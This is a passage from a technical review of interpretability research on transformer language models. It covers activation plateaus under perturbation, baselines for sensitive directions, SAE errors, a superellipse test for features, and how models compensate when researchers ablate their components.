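Plateaus don't require layer normalisation, although it is also nonlinear and could have produced them. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had retrained somewhat after removing layer normalisation, and the curves were almost the same. Layer normalisation may still contribute in ordinary models, because the activation becomes shorter near a boundary, so a disturbance of the same size changes its direction more.

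They also measured each MLP's sensitivity at each step along the path by computing ‖J‖, the size of the Jacobian that determines the average response to weak Gaussian noise. It was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary between them. The peak was broad in early layers and narrow in later ones, partly because the early layers had already pulled most of the points towards one end or the other. More neurons also switched on or off per unit of distance at the boundary than elsewhere. ‖J‖ combines sensitivity in every direction, so sensitivity along the path alone could be higher or lower than ‖J‖ suggests.

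These results limit what we can infer about redundancy from a plateau. If the output barely changes at first and then changes sharply, and this pattern depends on how the MLPs respond, that suggests the network is suppressing small perturbations nonlinearly rather than averaging over copies of a feature. A network can do this with only one copy of each feature.

### Tests on newer models

Janiak and colleagues report similar curves for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Google's Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later observed plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, and in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They rotated the last token's activation at an early layer, measured the response at the second-to-last layer, and took the median over 30 short web texts. Gemma may therefore be less of an exception than it seemed, although Janiak and colleagues don't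 say which Gemma model they tested.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise each curve by its plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at half of the largest response that both directions in a pair can reach. The angle is useful for comparing directions, but a straight line would also have one, so evidence for a plateau has to come from the shape of the curve.

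Finlayson and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated activations through a full circle and computed how far the output moved per degree. The output moved slowly around real activations and fastest at about 90° on either side, where the rotation had replaced the original direction with a random one. This agrees with the GPT-2 result.

Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones also lay in areas of low speed. But over several layers, a circle through two real activations crossed a ridge of high speed, while a circle through two artificial ones usually didn't. The height of the ridge distinguished real pairs from these artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. One broad area of low sensitivity probably surrounds all activations with roughly the right statistics, and ridges divide up the part of it that real text occupies. We may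 therefore learn little about a single activation from the low speed near it.

In many of their experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the context except the token that marks the beginning of the text. This isolates the MLPs but makes the conditions less natural for the model. They got similar results when they left the context in and repeated the test of the change in length from layer to layer.

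### Competing explanations

Nonaka argues that any continuous network must have some kind of plateau. He defines the plateau of an activation a as the connected set of points around it whose outputs lie within a chosen distance r of the output for a. Because each layer is continuous, a small enough disturbance at its input changes its output only slightly, and this holds through any number of layers. He suggests this could help explain why plateaus grow with depth, and notes that the argument applies even to a network with random weights.

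Continuity doesn't determine how large the plateau is. If every layer doubled small disturbances, a tolerance of 1 at the output would correspond to a tolerance of only about 0.001 ten layers earlier. Adding layers can therefore shrink a plateau as well as widen it. The untrained models of Janiak and colleagues also had many nonlinear layers, but their curves were nearly straight. Stacked nonlinear layers make plateaus possible, but training seems to make them wide and their edges steep.

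Training could produce these plateaus without any mechanism for correcting features. A model has to give different predictions after different tokens, but in training it never processes an activation halfway between two tokens. Its output can therefore change steeply in the gaps, where steep changes don't affect the training loss, and only slightly near the activations that occur in training. This would explain why random activations lack plateaus and why Janiak and colleagues found the sharpest steps between prompts with different last tokens. It also fits the small plateaus around unfamiliar combinations of SAE directions.

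Researchers often describe such areas as basins of attraction. In physics and mathematics, a basin is a set of starting points from which repeatedly applying the same rule leads to the same place. The term is only an analogy for a transformer, which has a limited number of layers, each with its own weights. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) make this point in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* and define their basins only by what the remaining layers do. In a GPT-style model, they suppressed the information that attention brings in from other tokens, from a chosen layer onwards. The predictions generally changed less when the suppression started later. Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that attention selects a region and the MLPs then stabilise the activation within it. This agrees with the freezing experiment, but a later start also suppresses fewer layers, so the effect would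 probably shrink anyway.

Another possibility is that real activations lie near a curved surface, often called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that later layers push disturbed activations back towards it. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) disturbed the residual stream and found that it quickly returned close to its original position, "akin to a pseudo-attractor". However, they observed this in a space reduced to a few dimensions, so the disturbance could have persisted in the dimensions left out.

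*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar recovery after adding a vector to the residual stream. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1. This can happen without any correction if the stream grows, because the same disturbance changes the direction of a longer vector less. But the disturbance's component along the added vector also shrank, which growth can't explain. Later layers either removed the disturbance or converted it into changes in other directions, as they would if they were using it.

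Finlayson and colleagues found signs that artificial activations become more like real ones as they pass through a transformer's layers. Real activations usually get longer from layer to layer. Artificial ones often got shorter at first, but after more layers their growth approached the normal rate. The researchers count this as error correction, but it is better evidence of a return to the manifold of real activations, because an artificial activation has no correct original to recover. A layer that moved every unusual activation to some ordinary one would produce the same result, even if it destroyed the information the activation carried.

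Error correction in the stricter sense requires later layers to remove the disturbance and keep the signal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that might do this. In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancelled what the layer before it had added. The cosine between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, and doubling the earlier contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and strengthened others.

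However, this cancellation can't be the general cause of plateaus, because it was absent from GPT-2 and Phi-3, which both have plateaus. Cancelling half of every disturbance also makes the response curve half as steep, but doesn't create a flat stretch with an edge. Patrawala and colleagues note that GPT-2 and Phi-3 both include dropout after their attention and MLP blocks, which might be why they lack the mechanism, but two models are too few to tell.

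These explanations are compatible. A network could learn stable regions because they protect its features from interference. Only the strict version of error correction predicts special sensitivity to the directions of individual features, and dose-response curves measured in random directions can't test that prediction.

A plateau also limits the effect of a disturbance only within the computation it covers. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed small disturbances of the prompt's input vectors while a model generated a long answer. The disturbed and undisturbed runs stayed close for a while, then separated in sudden jumps. Their Jacobian analysis found that attention and MLP blocks enlarge disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections counteract the growth. This result can be reconciled with the freezing experiment, in which the MLPs produced the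 plateaus, because an MLP can enlarge disturbances everywhere and still enlarge them far less near a real activation than at a boundary. Once a disturbance changes even one generated token, the two runs continue from different texts, and a plateau around the original activation no longer keeps them close.

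## Comparing random directions with feature directions

The effect of a push depends on its direction as well as its size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most sensitive directions they tested were up to 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones, measured by KL divergence. A claim that a model is especially sensitive to some feature therefore needs a baseline of other directions. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every entry is an isotropic baseline, meaning that every direction is equally likely. This baseline turned out to disturb the model unusually little, and two findings from 2024 looked much weaker once researchers used different baselines.

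### Pushes towards other real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel expected GPT-2 to be especially sensitive to feature directions, as the theory of Hänni and colleagues predicts. They had no list of GPT-2's true features, so they used the direction from one real activation to another as a substitute. They assumed that around 100 of perhaps 20,000 features are active in any real activation. Moving from one activation to another would then change a couple of hundred features by a lot, while a random push would change thousands of them slightly. If each feature has its own error-correction threshold, the move between activations should cross one sooner.

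The results fitted this prediction. Pushes towards other real activations changed the output sooner than pushes towards artificial activations with the same mean and covariance, both along straight lines and in rotations. Isotropic directions had far less effect than either, so Heimersheim and Mendel rejected them as a baseline. They also mixed the direction towards a real activation with two random directions, and the model became less sensitive as the random share grew. We would expect this if the real direction were a local peak of sensitivity, but they tested only two of the many ways to move away from that direction in a 768-dimensional space.

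### The dispute over SAE errors

The other finding concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose reconstruction of an activation a, written SAE(a), only approximates a. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested the effect of this error in GPT-2 Small by replacing a with SAE(a), then compared the result with moving a the same distance, ‖SAE(a) − a‖, in a direction chosen uniformly at random. The SAE error changed the model's predictions more in every layer, producing 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random change.

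Gurnee called these errors "pathological". In a summary of the work, Ameisen, Batson and colleagues wrote that the gap suggests the errors are systematic rather than random. If SAEs consistently missed something the model depends on, their directions would be an incomplete list of the model's features.

### Five baselines

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined both findings. They moved activations along a straight line, a + α·d, where d has length 1 and α is the length of the push. They compared five ways of choosing d:

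| Baseline | Direction d, before scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | g |
| Covariance-matched difference | c − a |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ |
| Real difference | r − a |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ |

The entries of g are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0. The vectors c, c₁ and c₂ are artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The vectors r, r₁ and r₂ are real activations from other texts. Heimersheim and Mendel had compared r − a with c − a, and Gurnee had compared SAE(a) − a with g.

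The two mixtures were new. If activations are sums of features, r₁ − r₂ is a combination of real features, some with negative strength, and doesn't involve a. Lee and Heimersheim applied each kind of push to layer 6 of GPT-2 Small at every token of 16,000 texts and averaged the KL divergence over about two million tokens.

### Why isotropic noise does so little

Covariance-matched mixtures changed the output considerably more than isotropic pushes of the same length. The small-noise formula suggests why. For a short push, the KL divergence is about ½α² · dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix from the theory section. If the activation has n dimensions, the average over isotropic directions is

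½α² · tr(F)/n.

For covariance-matched mixtures, it is about

½α² · tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of real activations. The first is a plain average of the model's sensitivity over all dimensions. The second gives more weight to dimensions in which real activations vary more. The two are equal if sensitivity is unrelated to variance, but a trained network has reason to respond most in the dimensions that carry differences between texts.

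In the earlier example with 40 sensitive dimensions out of 4,096, only 1% of the energy of isotropic noise goes into the sensitive dimensions. If real activations have 100 times as much variance in each of those 40 dimensions as in each of the others, a covariance-matched push puts about half of its energy there and has about 50 times the effect.

This largely explains Gurnee's result. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors are much more damaging than isotropic noise, but they found that covariance-matched mixture perturbations of the same length did about as much damage as the SAE errors. In layer 6, the two had nearly the same effect at every SAE sparsity tested. In other layers, the SAE errors were sometimes more harmful and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

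SAE errors can be systematic even if they are no more harmful than a realistic random perturbation. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Gurnee's comparison measured only how much the error changed the output, not whether the error was predictable.

Errors can also be large and harmless. Researchers train "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. Reconstructions from these SAEs tend to lie farther from the activation a than those from ordinary SAEs, but change the output less. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. A longer forum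 version of the paper suggests that the errors of end-to-end SAEs lie in parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy. A model could therefore tolerate these large errors without storing any information twice.

### Subtracting the original activation

Lee and Heimersheim also found that r − a changed the output more than r₁ − r₂, and c − a more than c₁ − c₂. Moving a fraction t of the way from a to r produces

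(1 − t)·a + t·r,

so halfway along, every feature of a has lost half its strength. A push of the same length along r₁ − r₂ adds other features but leaves those of a in place. If a and r are perpendicular and equally long, half of the squared length of r − a comes from removing a.

Removing features seems to do more damage than adding to them. Lee and Heimersheim cite a result by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which deleting an SAE feature changed the output much more than doubling it, although both move the activation the same distance. The size of the difference depends on the measure, though. For pushes in layer 2, it was clear in KL divergence but minimal in the distance between activations at layer 11.

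With mixtures, r₁ − r₂ had only slightly more effect than c₁ − c₂, so the gap that Heimersheim and Mendel had found almost disappeared. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying that baseline effects may largely explain its result.

But both directions in the original comparison subtract a, so the subtraction alone can't explain why r − a had more effect than c − a. A likely reason is that moving along r − a leads to a real activation, for which the model makes a definite prediction, while moving along c − a leads to an artificial one that may not correspond to any text. The output could then change sooner on the way to r because the activation enters another stable region, whether or not the model is especially sensitive to individual features.

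The same reasoning applies to rotations. Subtracting a makes no difference there because the formula keeps only the part of d perpendicular to a. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight pushes, so their correction doesn't directly cover the rotation results.

### What a control can rule out

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) still uses isotropic controls. It pushes activations along a direction that separates two languages and compares the effect with pushes of the same length in uniformly random directions. This comparison can show that not just any push of that length switches the language, but it can't show that the language direction has more effect than other directions in which activations vary a lot.

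The control also depends on what counts as an effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied how SAE features change a chatbot's persona. When the push was as strong as a typical feature, 72%, 60% and 40% of isotropic random directions in three layers had visible effects. None of these directions produced the persona of an AI assistant, although some SAE features did. The kind of change therefore distinguished features from random directions better than whether a change occurred.

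*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five controls. The first is isotropic in the whole space, the second is confined to a random subspace, and the third is confined to the subspace in which activations vary most. The last two follow the recent path of the activations from token to token. If an effect appears only from the third control onwards, the high-variance directions are probably responsible.

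### Testing better candidates for features

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAE directions that were inactive in the given text. Pushes along all of them changed the output more than isotropic pushes did, but whether they also had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture depended on the SAE's type and sparsity. Directions from SAEs that use fewer directions per token had larger effects. This could mean that those directions are closer to the model's true features, but as Lee and Heimersheim note in the forum version, the directions may just lie closer to high-variance dimensions.

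The preliminary study *Finding features in transformers* used contrastive directions instead. A contrastive direction is the average difference in activations between paired prompts that differ in a single concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The study compared male with female, English with Mandarin, and Python with Haskell, using thirty prompts on each side. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, rotations along contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than rotations along differences between random activations. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random differences.

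The plateau also ended at about the point where the model's behaviour changed. In the Qwen model, a rotation of about 20° towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the generated tokens Mandarin. However, the English-to-Mandarin direction subtracts an average English activation, and the test used English prompts, so rotating towards it may have removed part of the original activation, much as r − a does.

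High sensitivity is weak evidence of error correction, because a network whose response to a perturbation δ is purely quadratic, ½ δᵀFδ, also has sensitive and insensitive directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared each candidate feature with mixtures of two candidates.

### The superellipse test

For this test, p is an exponent and has nothing to do with the dropout rate p in earlier sections. The procedure has four steps:

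1. Take two candidate directions with a cosine below 0.1. Remove the part of each that lies along a, make the two exactly perpendicular, and scale them to length 1. Call the results d₁ and d₂.
2. Rotate a towards each direction separately and record the plateau-breaking angles, α₁ and α₂.
3. Rotate a towards mixtures of the two, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, with φ between 0° and 90°, and record the plateau-breaking angle α(φ) for each.
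4. Find the exponent p for which the following equation fits all the angles best:

(sin α(φ) · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

The sine of the angle is the size of the sideways push divided by the length of a. The equation follows if the response depends only on w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p, where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are their sensitivities. Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes the sensitivities, so high sensitivity alone doesn't raise the exponent.

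The equation describes a superellipse. If we plot the first fraction against the second, p = 2 gives a quarter of a circle. As p increases, the curve bulges outwards towards the corner of a square.

When p = 2, the response depends on the total size of the push, measured in units of each direction's threshold, and not on how the push is divided between the directions. A square would mean that each direction has an independent threshold, and the plateau ends only when the push along one direction crosses that direction's threshold. The rounding function in the theory section would behave this way, since two features at 0.3 are both below the threshold of 1/3.

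For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, φ is 45° and the equation becomes

2 · (sin α / (√2 · sin α₁))^p = 1.

Solving for the size of the push gives

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁.

When p = 2, the mixture has to go as far as a single direction to break the plateau. It has to go about 5% further when p = 2.3 and 41% further when p is infinite. If each single direction breaks the plateau at 40°, the mixture breaks it at about 42° when p = 2.3 and about 65° when p is infinite.

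### Results for six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran the main test on layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, with three kinds of candidate features and three controls. They built 33 contrastive directions for concepts such as gender, tense and wealth, for ten natural languages and for nine programming languages. The other candidates were the 33 most active directions of an SAE and directions from MELBO, which searches for perturbations with the largest effect on later layers.

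The controls were isotropic directions, PCA directions (those in which activations vary most) and random-difference directions. A random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations,

d = (1/30) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − rᵢ′), scaled to length 1.

This control resembles a contrastive direction and has the covariance of real activations, but the pairs used to compute it share no concept. It is the strictest of the three controls and follows from the work on mixtures.

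| Direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra distance for an even mixture, calculated from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The median for contrastive directions was 2.30. Their mean also stayed above 2 in the other five models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters) in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had observed plateaus. The mean was between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these models and changes to the set-up, such as later layers, straight pushes, other thresholds and KL divergence as the measure.

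The controls should be near 2 even if the network corrects errors feature by feature. A random direction changes many features slightly, and an even mixture of two random directions is another random direction, so there is no reason to expect the mixture to leave the plateau later than either one alone.

The SAE result is compatible with *Finding features in transformers*, which reported that the model was hardly more sensitive to SAE directions than to random ones. The exponent doesn't measure overall sensitivity, so a pair of directions can have little effect for its length and still have more effect than mixtures of the two. The two studies also chose SAE directions differently, so their results don't have to agree.

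### Imperfect directions and the toy model

A contrastive direction probably only approximates a true feature, because the prompts may differ in more than the intended concept and thirty pairs leave some random variation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that these errors lower the exponent, and that 2.3 is therefore probably an underestimate.

Gradually rotating 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered the median exponent p from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This doesn't show that there are better directions, with a higher p, near the contrastive ones.

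They then ran the test on an artificial network with known features. The network had 1,024 neurons, and its versions had between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Its task was to remove Gaussian noise from inputs with two active features. Its weights were random, and they adjusted only the overall strength of its input and output. Pairs of true features had exponents of 3 to 3.4, which means that an even mixture of two features has to go 12% to 15% further than either feature alone. The exponent was highest in the version with the most features per neuron.

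In one version of this network, the plateau ended at a perturbation size of about 4.2 for single features, 4.7 for an even mixture and 5.9 for random directions. When the tested directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, about the same as in the language models.

The language-model result could therefore come from directions that are about 37° away from the true features, or equally from accurate directions and a weaker mechanism. The toy model can't show which explanation is right. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the toy model's exact values because it differs so much from a language model.

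### Does a difference of 5% support error correction?

The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. For the pair "wealth" and "gender", with p = 2.40, the mixture has to go about 6% further, while the measured points lie on average 1.2% from the fitted curve. The contrastive interval, which accounts for each direction appearing in many pairs, is well above the intervals of all three controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval nearly reaches 2.

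The result also rules out explanations in which the response is an increasing function of a quadratic form, because p would then be exactly 2. This holds even if the function creates plateaus by staying flat up to a threshold and then jumping. Neither a plateau nor a difference in sensitivity between directions is therefore enough to produce a higher exponent.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. At 5%, it is much closer to what we would see if all mixtures behaved like single directions than if each direction had an independent threshold. But even the toy network, which does correct errors, shows only 12% to 15%. A small effect for two directions would also grow for larger mixtures. If the same formula held for k equally sensitive directions, an even mixture of all of them would have to go k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction. At p = 2.3, that is 35% further for 100 directions.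 Interference usually involves many features at once, so the effect for large mixtures would be more relevant to error correction than the effect for two, but the experiment tested only pairs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that even if plateaus come from general robustness or a return to the data manifold, the exponent shows that the network treats the candidate directions differently from their mixtures. This is a weaker claim than that the network corrects errors. The stable region around an activation might have nearly flat boundaries, each separating it from a region for a different kind of text, such as French or Python code. A push straight towards one boundary would then leave the stable region sooner than a push towards the corner between two, and the exponent would be above 2. The network could have learned such boundaries just to tell kinds of text apart.

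The exponent p is also a poor measure of redundancy. It would be the same whether a network stored a feature with its own threshold once or in ten places that all apply that threshold.

### Why a high exponent doesn't identify a feature

Because p above 2 seemed to distinguish features from random directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible p. In early results, they found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that p above 2 is "necessary but not sufficient" for a direction to be a feature. The results also weaken the argument that true features must have higher exponents than the contrastive directions, because something other than closeness to a feature can raise p.

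A later experiment raised doubts about the "necessary" part too. Ferreira da Silva applied the test to J-lens directions for 100 pairs of Chinese words at layer 36 of the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B. The J-lens, which assigns a direction to each token, comes from Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded that error correction does not favour these directions, although contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. English words were hard to test because their directions overlapped too much, with only one pair below the usual cosine limit of 0.1.

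The J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, so the researchers became less confident in both methods. Either the J-lens's directions aren't the model's features, or some directions that are useful for understanding a model have an exponent of about 2.

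## Deleting whole components and the problem of self-repair

Dropout zeroes scattered entries of an activation. Researchers also delete whole attention heads, MLP blocks or layers. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which amounts to dropping all its entries at once without scaling up anything else. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text. If the model still gives the right answer, it may have stored the same information elsewhere. The deletion may also have caused self-repair, in which later blocks receive a different input and their outputs change in ways that hide the loss.

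### Direct and total effect

Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, each final logit is a sum of contributions from all the components if the scale of the final normalisation is fixed. A head's direct effect on a token's logit is its own term in that sum. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers delete the head and recompute everything after it.

Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but deleting the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here that is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, so later parts of the model have made up for 1.5 of the 2 logits lost.

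They could have done this in at least two ways:

| | Head, intact model | Later block, intact model | Later block after deletion | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | +2 | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Suppression | +2 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Only the backup provides redundancy. The suppressing block subtracts 75% of whatever the head writes, so when the head is deleted it stops subtracting, and nothing left in the model supports the answer. Direct effect, total effect and self-repair are the same in both rows. Deleting the later block as well would distinguish the two cases, because the loss would rise to 2 logits with a backup but stay at 0.5 with suppression.

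### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and deleted one layer's attention or MLP output at a time by replacing it with that layer's output on other prompts. When they deleted attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the model's top token, and they lowered it less after a deletion.

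These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But almost all of the compensation at that layer came from weaker suppression by the MLPs, which makes it the least convincing evidence of stored copies in the experiment.

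Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported backup heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022 and suspected that training with dropout had produced them. But the Chinchilla model also shows self-repair, and it was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still strengthen the effect.

It is odd that a model would learn to compensate for a failure that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness to such failures. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that the residual stream holds a provisional answer and many components correct its remaining errors. On this view, later heads contribute little to a correction that an earlier head has already made, but they make it themselves if researchers delete that head. Rushing and Nanda support this explanation with heads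 they found in GPT-2 Medium that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. They also note evidence against it, which is that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads with basic functions, such as copying information from the previous token.

### Apparent repair through normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also extended the evidence from factual prompts to general text and from whole layers to single heads. In models including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

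Some heads in the very last layer also showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP block came after them. The cause was the final normalisation. Let S be the number by which it divides the stream before the deletion and S′ the number after it. If no other component responds, the change in the answer's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the deleted head's direct effect. Suppose the answer's logit is 12, the head contributes 2, and deleting it makes S/S′ equal to 1.05. The first term is +0.6 and the second is −2.1, so the logit falls by only 1.5 instead of 2. This looks like 0.5 logits of self-repair, but the normalisation has only stretched what was left. It stretches the other tokens' logits by the same factor, so it can't restore an answer that has fallen behind another token.

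S/S′ is usually above 1 because components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one reduces the norm of the residual stream. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a different head sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though that head had been supporting the answer.

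Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They calculated the percentage for each of the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and capped every value between 0% and 100%. The cap can change the average a lot. If normalisation restored 150% of the direct effect on three tokens and made the loss 60% worse on seven others, the capped average would be 30%, but the uncapped average would be 3%. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

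The figure is also a share of the direct effect, though the paper sometimes presents it as a share of self-repair. In the earlier example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.6 logits, which is 40% of the 1.5 logits of self-repair.

Single neurons in the last MLP block account for some of the remaining self-repair. Many of the neurons that compensated most had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the deletion, as in the suppression row of the table. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, but which neuron did this varied between prompts.

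### Backups and suppression in a known circuit

The best evidence for real backups comes from a simple task in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three "name-mover" heads contribute much of this prediction by copying the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Deleting all three heads reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

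Normalisation explains little of this, since the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much with the normalisation scale frozen. Deleting the backups and the name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate deletions added together, as we would expect if each group can partly replace the other. Gong and colleagues also deleted the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which reduced the margin by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other parts of the model probably compensated again.

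Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same task to separate the sources of compensation in models of different sizes. Their accounting is

actual loss = direct loss − released suppression − backup response − normalisation.

Direct loss is the contribution of the deleted heads. Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. Backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks. In GPT-2 XL, deleting ten heads that retrieve the name produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 was released suppression and 0.51 was backup response. Most of the rest came from normalisation.

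They then deleted heads worth about 0.8 logits in six Pythia models and held the responding heads at their original outputs. All figures are in logits, and a negative loss means that the margin grew:

| Model size | Direct loss | Actual loss | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
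| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model lost nothing, mostly because of released suppression. Holding its backups fixed produced a loss of only 0.15 logits, and holding the suppressors fixed as well added another 0.65. The larger models lost more because they had less suppression to release (about 5% of the margin at 12 billion parameters, compared with 25% at 410 million) and their backups restored less overall. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, holding both groups fixed made the loss twice the direct loss. The procedure itself can apparently do damage, so the last two columns show only roughly what each group contributes.

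Although these results come from one task with fixed sentence patterns, they show that a larger model won't necessarily tolerate deletion just because a smaller model in the same family does.

### Deletion as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most reported self-repair is a side effect of how researchers delete components. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a range of values, instead of deleting them, and measured how later units responded.

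They describe each value by a dose λ. If a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Removing the information about truth means a dose of 0, but common methods of deletion often miss it:

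- **Zero ablation.** Suppose the neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false one. For the true statement, setting it to zero is a dose of −4, so the neuron points towards "false" much more strongly than it does on the false statement itself. For the false statement, the same zero is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the signal that the deletion was meant to remove.
- **Mean ablation.** If the neuron's average is 4, the dose for this pair is exactly 0. But for a pair with the values 4.6 and 4.2, it is −2. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found with mean ablation was 5.1 in size.
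- **Resample ablation.** A value from another true statement changes almost nothing (a dose near +1), and one from a false statement reverses the signal (near −1). The dose is then close to a coin flip.

For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution E of most later units followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ.

Here, the slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core, and "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative γ, so they supported the right verdict more, or opposed it less, as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two other doses with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

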